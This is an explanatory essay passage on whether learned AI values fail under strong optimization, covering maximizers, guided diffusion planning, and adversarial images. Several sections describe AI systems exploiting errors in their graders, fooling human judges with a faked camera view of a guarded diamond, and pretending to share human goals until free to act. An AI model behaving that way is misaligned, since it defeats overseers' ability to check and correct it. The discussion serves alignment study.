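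Grace doubts that useful systems have to be maximizers. True maximization requires too much computation for any physical system, so real systems only approach it to different degrees. She describes a range from a thermostat, to a system that also controls the windows, to one that builds a mining empire to keep a room at 68 °F. A machine that tidies a house could consist of a huge number of fixed rules, such as where to move when its body is in the hallway. It would reliably tidy the house in familiar conditions, but it wouldn't search for new and strange ways to do so.

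She also argues that economic incentives don't clearly favour stronger maximization. If maximizing a slightly wrong goal causes damage, customers who can't state their goals exactly will prefer weaker maximization. Similarly, employers often prefer staff who follow rules predictably to staff who pursue the company's success in unforeseen ways. She adds that incentives would probably still favour more maximization than is good for society, because some of the harm would fall on other people.

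The critics' answer depends on how difficult the task is. Driving a car to an address doesn't require new methods, but a system that reliably achieves something all of humanity currently can't must, almost by definition, have found a new method. This doesn't establish that the method comes from unrestrained maximization of a learned score. For example, a program can find a new mathematical proof by searching very hard, and an exact checker, rather than a learned score, can confirm the result.

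### Designs that don't maximize a grader's output

Another response is that learned graders do have bad maxima, so nobody should build an agent whose goal is a high grade. In such an agent, one part proposes plans and another grades them. A plan that gets a high grade by exploiting the grader's errors fully achieves the agent's goal. As the proposer improves, it can find more of these plans, so the grader has to be reliable on every plan the proposer might produce.

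People don't seem to choose plans by searching for the one their own judgement would rate highest. Suppose a woman cares about her brother's health and learns of a drug that would make her permanently certain that he was well. Taking it would get the highest possible rating from her future self, but it would do nothing for him, so she refuses. Her concern for her brother affects which plans she considers and what she counts as success.

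On this view, a value can guide good decisions even if its maximum is strange. The experiments on brains make this plausible. Face neurons responded strongly to images that few people saw as faces, yet these neurons help people recognize faces very well. No other part of the brain is known to search for the image that excites them most.

It is less clear how to train an artificial system to hold values in this way, or how to tell that it does. The system would also still have to compare plans. If it used an imperfect judgement to pick one from a million, some errors in that judgement would affect the choice. The problem should be smaller if the system doesn't deliberately look for those errors, but a wide enough search over plans can still find them by accident.

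### Planning as guided sampling

Guided planning, which Janner and colleagues demonstrated with a diffusion model, is a compromise between imitating and maximizing. Its defenders say that a better generator makes plans more realistic and a better scorer makes them easier to steer towards a goal, but neither turns the system into a search for the highest score. They conclude that image generators don't have the problem of the maximized face, however much optimization power one adds.

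This is right if "optimization power" means computation, but not if it means the guidance scale. With a fixed scale, extra computation can make the sampling more accurate without giving the score more weight. Raising the scale does give the score more weight, and strongly guided images do go wrong. The defenders acknowledge this but regard an excessive guidance scale as a bad setting that a competent user would avoid.

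They also argue that the resulting failures would be less dangerous. An over-guided plan would be unrealistic, like a distorted face, so it would fail to work. The worrying case would be a realistic plan for the wrong outcome, which they compare to asking for a happy child and getting a convincing picture of a corpse. To prevent that, the scorer has to be accurate about realistic plans, which is easier than being accurate about every possible input. Still, an unrealistic plan can do harm if it fails halfway through, for example while a vehicle is carrying dangerous chemicals.

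A planner that stayed close to human plans couldn't do much that people hadn't thought of. The defenders' solution is to retrain the generator on its own plans and their simulated results, so that it gradually learns new ones. But repeated small steps can add up to strong maximization. If each round tilts the distribution by β = 1 and the result becomes the next prior, ten rounds give

p(x) exp(s(x)) exp(s(x)) … = p(x) exp(10s(x))

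In the example of people's heights, each round would raise the average by only 10 cm, but after 20 rounds it would be 370 cm. Limiting each step limits the total only if the prior stays fixed or something corrects the score along the way.

The defenders would correct the scorer by retraining it as the planner improves. This is reasonable, since GAN training does something similar, but it needs correct labels for the new plans. If people stop supplying them, the planner can start to exploit the scorer. Even with correct labels, retraining may not be enough, since Nguyen and colleagues could still fool most of their retrained digit classifiers.

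### A diffusion model that has never seen a face

Critics of guided planning say that staying close to a prior makes results more typical but less good. This matters little for faces, which are common in the training images. But a very good future might be unlike anything that has existed. For example, a model of the world in 1700 would have given a very low probability to a future without smallpox.

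One critic turned this into a testable prediction: if someone trained a diffusion model on all kinds of images except those containing faces, then used a classifier to guide it towards faces, good, natural-looking faces would be very hard or impossible to get.

The tilted distribution shows what the answer depends on. Suppose the model gives a total probability of F to images of faces and G to odd images that fool the classifier, with average scores of s_F and s_G. If the scores vary little within each group, the odds of a face after tilting are about

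(F / G) exp(β(s_F − s_G))

If F is 10⁻¹⁰⁰ and G is 10⁻²⁰, the classifier's scores have to offset a factor of 10⁸⁰. This requires a β above about 18 if the classifier scores faces 10 points higher than the odd images, and no β is large enough if it scores both equally. The prediction should therefore be right for a classifier that the odd images easily fool, but it could be wrong for a sufficiently reliable one.

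Nobody appears to have published this exact test, and the nearest evidence is mixed. Zhou and colleagues' face-only prior gave somewhat worse images for features unrelated to faces, and Sehwag and colleagues needed a second guide to get well-made images of rare subjects. But Kazemi and colleagues made likenesses of celebrities from CLIP without a generator, so the facial features must have come from the scorer. "Impossible" therefore seems too strong for recognizable faces, although those pictures were not convincing photographs.

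A proper test would guide the same model with an ordinary classifier and a robust one, at several guidance scales, and ask people to rate the faces. The hardest part would be removing faces from the model's training images, because statues, dolls and animals also have them. A good result would show that a reliable score can guide a model to generate something absent from its training images. But the classifier would still have learned from photographs of faces, and nobody has examples of the distant future to train on.

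### Rare mistakes and mistakes people can't see

Another objection, which applies even to a system that only samples, is that good average performance isn't enough when a single error can be catastrophic and nobody can correct it. If a face generator produces one monstrous face in a million, nobody is hurt, and engineers can use the mistake to improve the model. If a powerful system makes an irreversible mistake in one decision in a million, it has only a 37% chance of getting through a million decisions without one. Over ten million decisions, the chance falls to about one in 22,000.

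One reply is that an error rate of one in a million would still be very good news. Some people expect most advanced systems to aim consistently at a future without value, and a system whose actions are nearly all beneficial would be much safer than that, especially if others can repair the damage from its occasional mistakes. Both the worry and the reply are reasonable, and the choice between them depends on how many mistakes would be irreversible. But maximization makes the worry worse, because a search can select the one case in a million every time.

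Faces are also unusually easy to check. If a picture looks like a face to everyone who examines it, there is little they could be wrong about. Plans are harder to check because a terrible plan can look excellent. Suppose a system has to keep a diamond safe in a locked room, and people check on it through a camera. A photograph of the diamond in front of the lens would satisfy them even after a thief had taken the real one. Replacing the learned scorer with many careful human judges wouldn't solve this, because a search for plans they approve of could also find the photograph.

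One suggestion is to give a low score to any future that the judges are unsure or disagree about. This would rule out many bizarre proposals, but the photograph would pass because the judges would all be confident that the diamond was there. The strange images from classifiers don't demonstrate this problem, since people immediately see that something is wrong with them. In this respect, the face comparison is too favourable to learned values, even if the most face-like image looks perfectly human.

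### Knowing human values and acting on them

Some critics say they never doubted that an advanced system would understand human values. It would learn them as it learned chemistry or engineering, because understanding values helps to predict what people do. The difficulty, they say, is getting it to act on those values. A system could predict exactly how angry people would be about a plan and carry it out anyway. On this view, neither good faces nor good models of human values show that a system will act on them.

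Defenders answer that getting a machine to learn human values early was once part of the problem, because many people in the 2000s doubted that it could learn something so complicated before it became dangerous. If a network can recognize good outcomes while it is still easy to control, developers can use that knowledge to train a safer system. The two sides remember the earlier debate differently. Old writings could settle what people argued then, but not whether training a system on a learned score would give it the values the score represents.

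Grace accepts that training might accidentally produce a system with different goals that pretends to share ours until it is free to act. Its values could be arbitrarily far from the ones it was trained on, and her argument that they should be close applies only if developers avoid this. The most face-like image doesn't help judge this risk, because it shows what a network scores highly, whereas such a system would know the right score and pursue something else.

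### Experiments and forecasts

Experiments could answer several questions in this dispute: whether the image that a given network scores as most face-like looks human, whether a model that has never seen a face can be steered to produce a good one, and how quickly a learned score fails as the search for high scores gets stronger. The answers will probably differ between networks, as they have so far.

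Other questions require forecasts about systems that don't exist yet. Grace says that if she is right about goals, we might see many AI systems try to make money, direct traffic or win elections without showing any desire to reorganize the universe. A system working for Walmart would make strategic plans and study its competitors, but it wouldn't build nanotechnology to manipulate everyone's brains. Companies that wanted systems without goals of their own could easily build them, and training would never unexpectedly produce an agent.

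Her critics expect competition to push developers past that point. If one party uses AI to place election advertisements, the other party has to beat an opponent with AI, which is harder. Each side then has a reason to allow a wider search for unusual plans. Developers would avoid a system they knew would cause a disaster, but the critics fear a method could work well up to some level of ability and then fail suddenly. Evidence from image networks can show that such failures are possible, but not how far developers will push a search or whether they will notice the failure in time.
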